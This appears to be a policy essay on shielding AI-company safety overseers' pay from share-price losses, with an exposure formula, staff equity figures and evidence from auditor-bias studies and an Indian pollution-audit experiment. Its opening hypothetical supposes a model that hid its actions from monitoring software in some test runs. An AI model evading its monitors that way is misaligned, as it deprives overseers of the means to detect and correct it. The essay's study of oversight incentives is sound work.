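# Insulating the pay of AI overseers from the fortunes of the firms they oversee

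## Who oversees AI companies, and how their pay can bias them

AI companies rely on a fairly small number of people to judge whether a new AI system is safe to build or release. These people include company employees, members of the company's board or of a trust above it, people from outside organisations, and government officials. Many of them would lose money by deciding against the company, because they own its shares, are paid by it, can be dismissed by it or hope to work for it one day. Insulating their pay means arranging it so that they lose little or no money when they make a decision the company dislikes. Judges, auditors, company directors, bankers and regulators faced versions of this problem long before AI companies existed, and much of the evidence on how to handle it comes from their experience.

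Suppose an evaluator on the risk team of an AI company owns $2 million of the company's shares, and the company has promised her another $2 million of shares if she stays three more years. Two weeks before the launch of a new model, her team finds that the model seems to have hidden its actions from its monitoring software in a few of several hundred test runs. The cause may be a real fault in the model or a flaw in the test. She can recommend launching on time with closer monitoring, or delaying three months to find out. If a delay makes the share price fall 10 per cent, she stands to lose $400,000. She therefore has a financial reason to blame the test, even though nobody has threatened or bribed her.

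Real share prices have moved much further than the imaginary evaluator's. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and fell towards $1 trillion later that month. Shares held through that fall would have lost roughly two-fifths of their value.

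The evaluator is an overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to judge an AI company's risks, wherever they work. Recommending the delay would be a costly action, which is a decision or finding that lowers the company's expected profit. Her exposure is the money she can expect to lose by taking that action, here $400,000 if the price is certain to fall and less if a fall is only likely. Insulation is any arrangement that brings exposure close to zero.

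### Four kinds of overseer

Risk staff inside the company are closest to the models. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advertised for a "head of preparedness" at $555,000 a year plus equity (a stake in the company's ownership, usually in shares or rights to shares). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties include running tests of what models can do, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its use. This work feeds into decisions on whether and how to release a model. The head of preparedness can therefore set conditions, but the description suggests that he or she has a strong influence on the release decision without making it.

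Boards and trusts oversee management. Anthropic says the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust it created hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. Based on that description, a trustee who wanted to hold back a particular model would have to persuade those directors or replace them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. OpenAI instead has a safety committee of directors.

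Outside evaluators are organisations that test a company's models and examine its practices without belonging to it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto publication of their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups the following month. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These evaluators can embarrass a company into delaying a launch by publishing what they find, but they have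 no power to stop it themselves.

Government officials also test models, mostly through national AI safety or security institutes, and their authority varies even within a single test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of ten such bodies in three joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, the British and Singaporean institutes led the main testing and analysis. Staff of Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records do not show them running a model themselves. The paper concludes that taking part in an evaluation does not in itself give an institute authority over it. Leading an evaluation does not give an institute power over the company either. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models and reports on them, but it is not a regulator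 and cannot grant or refuse licences. A company would have far more to gain from buying influence over an official whose agency could legally keep its product off the market.

### Shares, vesting and capture

A share is a part of a company's ownership. Its price depends largely on what buyers expect the company to earn, so news that an important product will be late tends to lower it. Staff who are paid in shares usually get them by vesting, which means the company promises a certain number and the employee comes to own them in stages by staying in the job. Employees own vested shares outright but normally lose unvested ones when they leave, often even if the company dismisses them.

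Vested shares lose value if the price falls, so they discourage overseers from making findings that would alarm investors. Unvested shares carry the same risk, and overseers also lose all of them if they resign in protest or their employer retaliates.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, illustrates the second risk. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months and gave up all his Anthropic shares, because none vested until staff had completed six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a warning about the whole industry could cost him money, while a warning about Anthropic alone might conceivably earn him some. Nothing suggests that this affected what he said, but it shows why a list of an overseer's interests has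 to include stakes in the company's rivals.

Capture is an overseer's drift towards serving the interests of the people overseen. It need not involve a bribe or a lie. Most safety evidence leaves room for judgement, and an overseer with a stake in the answer can slightly favour the convenient reading each time while believing every word of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. A financial stake can bias an overseer's judgement in such cases, where no one could later prove that the overseer had read the evidence wrongly.

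### Scholl's argument for cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes on AI risk, argued that AI companies were neglecting the basic precaution of paying risk evaluators in cash. Nearly all their staff, including those who decided whether new models were safe to build and release, received a substantial part of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Almost everyone inside these companies whose job was to warn of danger therefore risked losing a great deal of money by doing so.

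A strength of the argument is that it does not depend on anyone's bad character, and the remedy affects only a small part of the payroll. Its weaker point is the link between caution and a falling share price. Shareholders also lose when a product causes a disaster, so an evaluator who owns shares has some reason to catch a fault that would quickly and visibly hurt the company. That reason weakens when the harm would fall on outsiders, arrive years later, or be so large that share prices would no longer matter. These are the harms from advanced AI that worry people most, so the argument still holds, though less strongly for ordinary product failures.

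Deciding whom the remedy should cover is harder. The specialists who run the tests are few, but executives usually make the final decision and often own far more of the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has an estimated net worth of $15.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Paying the imaginary evaluator in cash would remove one bias from her judgement but leave the same bias with whoever receives her recommendation. Some critics also object that a warning carries more weight when the person who gives it loses money by giving it.

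Companies have since changed the terms for outsiders more than for their own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need independence and "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Anthropic's trustees hold none either. The older practice seems to continue inside the companies. More than a year after Scholl wrote, OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness still offered equity on top of the salary, even though that role is close to the clearest example of the job he had in mind. No leading AI company appears to have announced that it pays its in-house risk staff only in cash, though an individual could have negotiated such terms privately.

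Fore relays a report that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had answered that this would not be a happy outcome. The question may help the company find people who would bear the loss calmly, but it does not reduce the loss. Candidates also answer before they own any shares, so their answers are a poor guide to how they will interpret a borderline result once those shares are worth millions.

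### Five routes from money to judgement

Shares are the most visible way for money to influence an overseer, but an overseer with no shares may still keep quiet to protect a salary. Someone designing an oversight role has five things to check: who pays the overseer, how much, whether anyone can take away the pay or the post, what form the pay takes, and what job the overseer might take next.

Who pays matters most clearly for outside evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund collects money from many companies under fixed rules, and a separate body pays the overseers from it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more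 than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators to accept no payment that depends on their findings, to be neither owned nor governed by AI companies, and to have no other significant business with them. These conditions rule out a bonus for a favorable report but allow a flat fee, so evaluators may still have a reason to please the company if they want it to renew their contract.

Both low and high pay can bias an overseer. According to Fore, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026. A public institute that pays its testers a fraction of this gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that could hire them. Generous pay from the company makes an overseer depend on keeping the current job. A head of preparedness earning $555,000 will think harder before starting a quarrel with the company if other employers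 would pay only half as much than if several would match the salary.

Overseers can depend on others for more than money, and whoever grants a benefit can often withdraw it. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, who described how researchers dependent on the industry's computers and models feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access. In their own method, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, because the provider of the technology cannot cancel it at will. They treat free computing credits from that provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. The same test of who could end an arrangement, and on what grounds, works for a salary, a board seat or an office pass.

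The form of an overseer's pay determines which events change its value. A fixed salary stays the same whether or not a model ships on time. Shares lose value when the company's share price falls, and an overseer loses a bonus tied to a launch if the company cancels it.

Finally, people move between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them (the "revolving door"), and an overseer may go easy on a likely future employer even if that company pays them nothing now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between AI companies and audit work in either direction. The prospect of a takeover can bias a whole organisation in the same way. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four groups now assessing its models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned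 it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but the reported price gives an idea of what a successful evaluator might be offered, and no rule about salaries or share ownership would cover such an offer.

Which routes apply depends on the overseer. The imaginary evaluator faces all five. An Anthropic trustee has no shares, so the fee and the security of the post are left to examine. For an official on a protected public salary, the most likely source of pressure is the next job.

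### What insulation cannot supply

Insulating overseers' pay removes a reason to stay silent, but it doesn't give them competence, information or power. If the company had paid the imaginary evaluator in cash from the start, she would look at the odd test runs without $400,000 depending on one interpretation of them. She would still need the skill to tell a deceptive model from a faulty test, the logs to settle the question, and a superior willing or obliged to act on the answer.

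Overseers most visibly lack information at present. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic and disclose that the company had used its right to redact. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Under similar terms at OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. These restrictions are unrelated to pay, so even perfectly insulating overseers' pay would leave both in place.

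Power is harder to judge from outside, because formal documents can mislead. In *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) studies companies that adopt unusual structures in the name of responsible AI, and urges policymakers to look past formal features and ask how power is actually allocated. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in real decisions. A company could meet every standard for insulating its overseers and still launch a model without regard to their findings.

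## Estimating what an overseer would lose by acting

Before anyone can insulate an overseer's pay, they need a rough figure for what the overseer stands to lose. The money usually comes from three places, and one formula adds them up:

**exposure = (value of shares held × expected fall in price) + (added chance of dismissal × pay lost) + (added chance of losing a future job × value of that job)**

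Each term is the difference between what the overseer would lose by taking the costly action and what she would lose by not taking it. If the company was going to close an evaluator's team next month anyway, the closure adds nothing to her exposure, because she would lose the job whatever she found.

### How to estimate each term

The value of the shares is the easiest figure to find, since the company records it. It should include options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average fixed price of $2.91 when the company listed at $83 a share. An option with a fixed price that far below the share price behaves almost like a share. When the share price falls 10 per cent, the option loses slightly more than 10 per cent of its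 value.

Newer options are much more sensitive to the share price. Suppose a recent hire has the right to buy at $83 and the shares trade at $97.17, where Anthropic's closed on their first day. Exercising the option immediately would bring in $14.17 a share. If the share price then fell 10 per cent, it would bring in $4.45, less than a third as much. For options like these, it is better to calculate the loss directly than to multiply the options' value by the percentage fall in the share price.

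The expected fall is harder to estimate, because share prices move for many reasons. The formula should include only the extra fall that a delay would cause. Anthropic's shares, for example, closed 13 per cent below their opening price on the first day of trading, but an evaluator would have suffered that loss whatever she recommended. Past reactions to bad commercial news give a rough guide to the size of the extra fall. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic lost about 4 per cent of its value on news that its revenue had grown by only 45 per cent in a quarter, although traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period. This suggests that a 10 per cent fall is plausible for a long delay to a leading model and probably too high for a short one.

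The fall also depends on what else the company sells. Cameron describes Anthropic as one of the few "pure-play" AI companies, so news about its models affects nearly all of its value. Staff at Google DeepMind hold shares in Alphabet, which also owns a search engine and a large advertising business, so the same delay should move Alphabet's price much less.

Dismissal here means losing the post in any way because of the finding, including through a transfer to other work or, for an outside evaluator, the company not renewing the contract. Companies do not publish the figures needed to calculate the chance of dismissal, so a designer has to judge it from who can remove the overseer, on what grounds, and what happened to earlier dissenters.

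The pay lost is usually less than the overseer's whole salary. It is the difference between what she earns now and what she would earn elsewhere, for as long as that difference lasts, plus any unvested shares she would forfeit. Unvested shares also count in the first term, because they lose value if she stays.

The last term covers future jobs the overseer might miss out on by acting, such as a job at the company for someone who is now a government tester. Its value is again the extra pay over the next best job, excluding any income already counted under dismissal. The term can be negative, because a tester known for stopping a dangerous launch might be more attractive to a regulator or a rival, which would reduce the exposure.

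### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator holds $1.8 million of vested shares and no unvested ones. She is deciding whether to recommend a delay that would cut the share price by 10 per cent, which would cost her $180,000. Recommending it would also make her dismissal 15 percentage points more likely. Dismissal would cost her $800,000 in earnings ($400,000 a year for two years), so the expected loss is $120,000. She also hopes for a later job worth an extra $1 million, and the recommendation would make it 10 percentage points less likely, an expected loss of $100,000. Her total exposure, the sum of these three losses, is $400,000.

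Shares account for less than half of that total. If the company had paid her the same amount entirely in cash, and she had invested none of it in company shares, her exposure would still be $220,000.

The calculation so far assumes that the company would follow her recommendation. If the recommendation has only a one-in-five chance of changing the decision, the expected loss on her shares drops to $36,000, because the price falls only if the delay happens. Her managers may resent an objection they overrule as much as one they accept, so the other two terms could stay the same, leaving an exposure of $256,000. An evaluator can therefore face most of the personal loss from a warning even when it is unlikely to change the decision. If the warning became public, the price might fall even without a delay, which would raise the expected loss on her shares again.

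The risk of an accident offsets part of this loss. Suppose that launching on time carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would make her shares worthless, and that the delay would remove this risk completely. Keeping quiet then carries an expected loss of $36,000, which reduces the net loss on her shares from speaking up to $144,000. The two losses are equal only if the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, the same as the expected fall in the share price. Few people outside the company would accept a 2 per cent chance of a disaster large enough to destroy it, yet at that level of risk her shares still give her a reason to favour the launch. The offset is smaller if the delay would remove only part of the risk.

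| Invented case | Shares | Dismissal | Future job | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $180,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| One-in-five chance of changing the decision | $36,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $256,000 |
| 2% chance of a ruinous accident without the delay | $144,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $364,000 |
| 10% chance of a ruinous accident without the delay | $0 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
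| $10 million of vested shares | $1,000,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $1,220,000 |

Unvested shares would add more to her exposure than vested shares of the same value. Suppose she held another $1 million in unvested shares and was certain to keep her job if she did not act. The fall in price would cost her $100,000, and the 15 per cent chance of forfeiting the remaining $900,000 would add an expected loss of $135,000. Her exposure would rise from $400,000 to $635,000.

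These probabilities are imprecise, so a designer should try low and high values. In the original example, a price fall of 4 per cent and an extra 5 percentage points of risk to both the overseer's present and future jobs give an estimated loss of $162,000. A price fall of 13 per cent, with an extra 25 points of risk for dismissal and 20 for the future job, gives $634,000. The total is therefore only a rough guide. The formula is more useful for showing which term is largest, since each needs a different remedy. If a government tester's whole exposure comes from a future job, changing the form of her present pay would not reduce it.

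### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold

For Anthropic, $1.8 million of shares is low. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) put the combined holdings of its 5,300 staff at $232 billion at the offer price, an average of roughly $44 million each. Early employees with very large stakes pull that average up. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reported that about 5,100 employees had more than $1 million, 2,800 had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million.

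These are outside estimates of paper wealth, and they disagree. Fore cites a count of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, while IANS reports 600. The estimates probably include unvested awards, and they do not show what risk staff hold. Still, if 2,800 of 5,300 employees have more than $10 million, the median employee does too. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost someone with $10 million of shares $1 million. With that holding, shares would make up about four-fifths of the exposure in the example.

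Anthropic's staff cannot quickly escape this position by selling their stock. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An evaluator who started with $10 million in stock and sold all she could on the first day would still have had $9 million that depended on the next model.

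OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Accounts for its British arm suggest a similar scale, with total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. An employee who would forfeit two years of average stock pay on dismissal has $3 million at risk. If a finding made dismissal 15 percentage points more likely, the expected loss from that alone would be $450,000, more than the whole exposure in the example.

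Some staff have already turned large holdings into cash. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold vested shares for $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by HODL FM. By June 2026, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion between them, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Sellers can no longer lose money on the shares they sold, and someone with $11 million in the bank can bear a $400,000 loss far more easily than someone with a mortgage and no savings. The formula omits an overseer's other wealth, so a designer should consider that as well.

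The example is therefore realistic but modest. It might fit a fairly recent hire, while a long-serving evaluator at either company could easily have several times as much exposure.

### Bias without a calculation

Very few evaluators would work out a figure like this before reading their test results, but psychologists who study conflicts of interest have mostly concluded that money can influence people who haven't consciously weighed it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. The formula would matter less if the influence were always conscious, because honest people could then decide to ignore the money.

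Auditors are a natural group to test, since they judge a company's accounts while the company pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, with an average of five years' experience. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in it. They all then said whether they would accept the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were.

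Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor (p = .037; if the role had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 4 times in 100). The difference is fairly small, at a little over a third of a standard deviation. The auditors' own figures also favoured the company that had supposedly hired them, but this effect was not statistically significant.

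The result is weak on its own, but a few words about who had hired the auditors still seem to have made some difference, under conditions that made an effect hard to produce. There was no real client, nobody's fee depended on the answer, and the auditors did not have to justify their decisions to anyone. The consent form was even titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, so they had good reason to be careful.

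The auditors might have known that their answers were too generous and given them anyway. Moore and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate what people say from what they believe. They put 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company. The agents advised their clients on its value, and then each gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked them to be as impartial as possible and paid them an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of eight professors.

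Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. The agents had a financial reason to be accurate, and their clients would never see the figures, so most agents probably believed what they wrote.

The agents also underestimated how much their role had biased them. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, while buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These estimates add up to about $1 million, but the actual gap between the two groups' valuations was nearly $8 million.

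A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how much contact the agents had with their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. Private valuations were again far apart, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. The kind of contact made no significant difference. When the experimenters offered the agents a bet on their own accuracy, 57 per cent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

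These results are open to other interpretations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have kept their private figures close to their public ones to appear consistent. The participants in the second and third experiments were mostly young people playing a role for an hour, and none risked a penalty for getting it wrong. Some accounting researchers argue that the threat of lawsuits pushes real auditors back towards honesty. Moore and colleagues reply that an unhappy client is a more immediate concern than a distant and uncertain punishment. The lawsuit objection carries less weight for AI evaluators, who have no professional licence to lose.

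### Small stakes and disclosure

The second experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received $3 plus a share of their client's gains, and some received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business" that the client could award after reading their advice. The private valuations were about equally biased under all three schemes, even though the flat-fee agents had nothing to gain from favouring their clients.

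Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. Those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged only 17 per cent of the time, while the other agents did so about half the time. Two-thirds of the changes they proposed pushed the valuation further in the client's favour, so their low endorsement rate was not a sign of independence. An outside evaluator who hopes an AI company will renew a contract is in a similar position.

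The size of a stake may still matter. Fewer than 20 agents worked under each scheme, and the sums were a few dollars, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect and can't show how a loss of $400,000 would affect judgement. It does give a designer reason to doubt that bias shrinks in proportion to exposure. Halving an evaluator's shares halves the first term of the formula, but her judgement may improve by much less. The results also don't support a threshold below which a holding is harmless. Eliminating exposure would still leave the bias that comes from working for one side, which appeared in these experiments even without any financial stake in the client's success. Changing whom the overseer answers to may reduce that bias. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully after an experiment changed, among other things, who chose and paid them.

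Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. A company could publish its evaluators' shareholdings so that readers of their reports could allow for any bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, that people cannot accurately allow for a conflict even when they know about it, and that disclosing one could make the auditor more biased. An adviser who has warned the reader may feel freer to give biased advice. A doctoral dissertation by Cain, which Moore and Loewenstein supervised, sets out many further shortcomings of disclosure. Much of this criticism comes from one circle of researchers, so more support from other researchers would strengthen it.

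The second experiment suggests why allowing for a conflict is so hard. The agents knew exactly what role they had played and how they had reached their figures, yet they accounted for only about an eighth of the gap. A board member who reads that an evaluator owns $1.8 million of shares knows much less. She can tell which way the evaluator might lean, but not whether the true risk is slightly higher than the report suggests or several times higher. Disclosure is still worth having because without a list of an overseer's shares, contracts and job prospects, nobody outside the company can estimate the exposure or decide who should step aside from a decision.

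## Deciding who pays the overseer

An outside evaluator that owns no shares in an AI company may still depend on it for income. If the company chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, the evaluator has a reason to avoid findings the company would dislike. If an evaluation firm earns $2 million a year from one AI company, and a harsh report would make the company 25 percentage points less likely to renew the contract, the report costs the firm an expected $500,000 of revenue in the following year alone. The people who write the report may earn flat salaries, but some of their jobs depend on that revenue.

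A company's freedom to choose its evaluator matters even if no evaluator ever gives in to this pressure. Some honest evaluators read ambiguous evidence more strictly than others. Even if fees are flat, when companies tend to hire the lenient evaluators, those evaluators grow and the strict ones shrink. After some years, most reports come from lenient evaluators, although no evaluator has changed its judgements.

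Companies normally pay their own staff and directors, so the question of who should pay arises mostly for outside evaluators and officials.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and similar investments by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to grade packages of debt, and a bank that did not get AAA from one agency would go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Packages of risky mortgages got AAA, investors relied on that grade, and the packages lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

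The collapse does not by itself show that the fees caused the mistakes, because an agency could have honestly misjudged the housing market. Two studies from 2011, both summarised in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), offer stronger evidence. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex packages of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades, which suggests that a lack of skill was not the whole problem.

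In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. This stops a bank from withholding the fee after a low rating, but the bank can still take its next package to another agency. Five years later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

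### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform on factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The smaller of these plants each hire and pay a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certificate.

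Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

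1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that rechecks took place, but the visits were unannounced.
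4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To measure honesty under the old rules, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Of the auditors' readings, 29 per cent falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. Under the new rules, a false pass was 23 percentage points less likely, a fall of 80 per cent.

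Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under one set with its own work under the other, so more honest firms joining the new scheme would not explain it. This is perhaps the study's most useful finding for anyone designing an overseer's pay, because it means that the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed.

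The plants changed their behaviour too. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. An honest report about an AI model might achieve much less if no recipient can impose a comparable penalty.

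*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, also describes a test of whether more government inspections would help. Extra visits raised the average number of inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors recorded more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. The researchers thought the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps away from a punishment. These results were preliminary and do not prove that the audit reform worked better than the extra inspections.

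The four parts of the reform were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, or whether paying auditors from a central pool would work alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no rechecks could keep the money and invent the readings, or take a second payment from the plant. Rechecks alone would do little while plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting business. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fee would not have covered the cost of an honest audit. The researchers found some evidence that pay for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year, but they had not randomised that comparison.

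Copying the package for AI would be difficult, mainly because of the rechecks. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. If an evaluator concludes that a model might deceive its developer, a second team can rerun the tests and confirm the raw results but may still disagree about what they mean. Paying evaluators to agree with the second team might teach them to guess its opinion. Rechecks would be safer for the facts, such as whether the evaluator ran every test it reported, than for the final judgement.

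Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes that often specialise in different risks. Finally, the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the pool themselves, so their results don't show whether an industry would resist paying into one.

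### Who can cut the money

Whatever the source of funding, somebody can stop the payments, and a designer should know who that is and how easily they could do it.

| Source of money | Who normally chooses the evaluator | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The company | The company, by not renewing the contract |
| Company-funded trust | Set by the trust's rules | The company, by adding nothing once the trust runs low |
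| Mandatory levy | A public or independent body | Lawmakers, or the agency that approves the budget |
| Drug-review fee | The regulator, which does the work itself | Lawmakers |
| Taxes | The government | Lawmakers and ministers |
| Donations | The evaluator itself, if companies cooperate | The donors |

A firm can pay for its oversight without choosing the overseer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense. According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer. A reviewer appointed by the regulator has much less reason to please the firm, even though the firm still pays. Preventing an AI company from choosing its overseer may therefore matter more than having someone else pay, and it would cost taxpayers nothing.

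Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used a trust to pay its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust initially received $130 million to cover six years, and it is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back. A legal entity belonging to the trust holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a contract. This protects individual members well, but the board as a whole is less secure because it depends entirely on Meta for further payments, which the company has made from time to time. The board's independence therefore weakens as the balance runs down. An AI company that set up a similar trust could reduce this problem by binding itself to keep, say, three years of costs in the fund at all times.

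Under a mandatory levy, a company cannot choose whether to pay. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit public companies. The law requires those companies and certain brokers to fund the board, and a company that refuses faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial markets regulator, approves the board's budget, so a company that dislikes the board's work cannot reduce the board's income without persuading the commission or Congress. But the levy covers only the supervision of auditors, and public companies still pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a better model for collecting money than for paying the people who do the evaluations.

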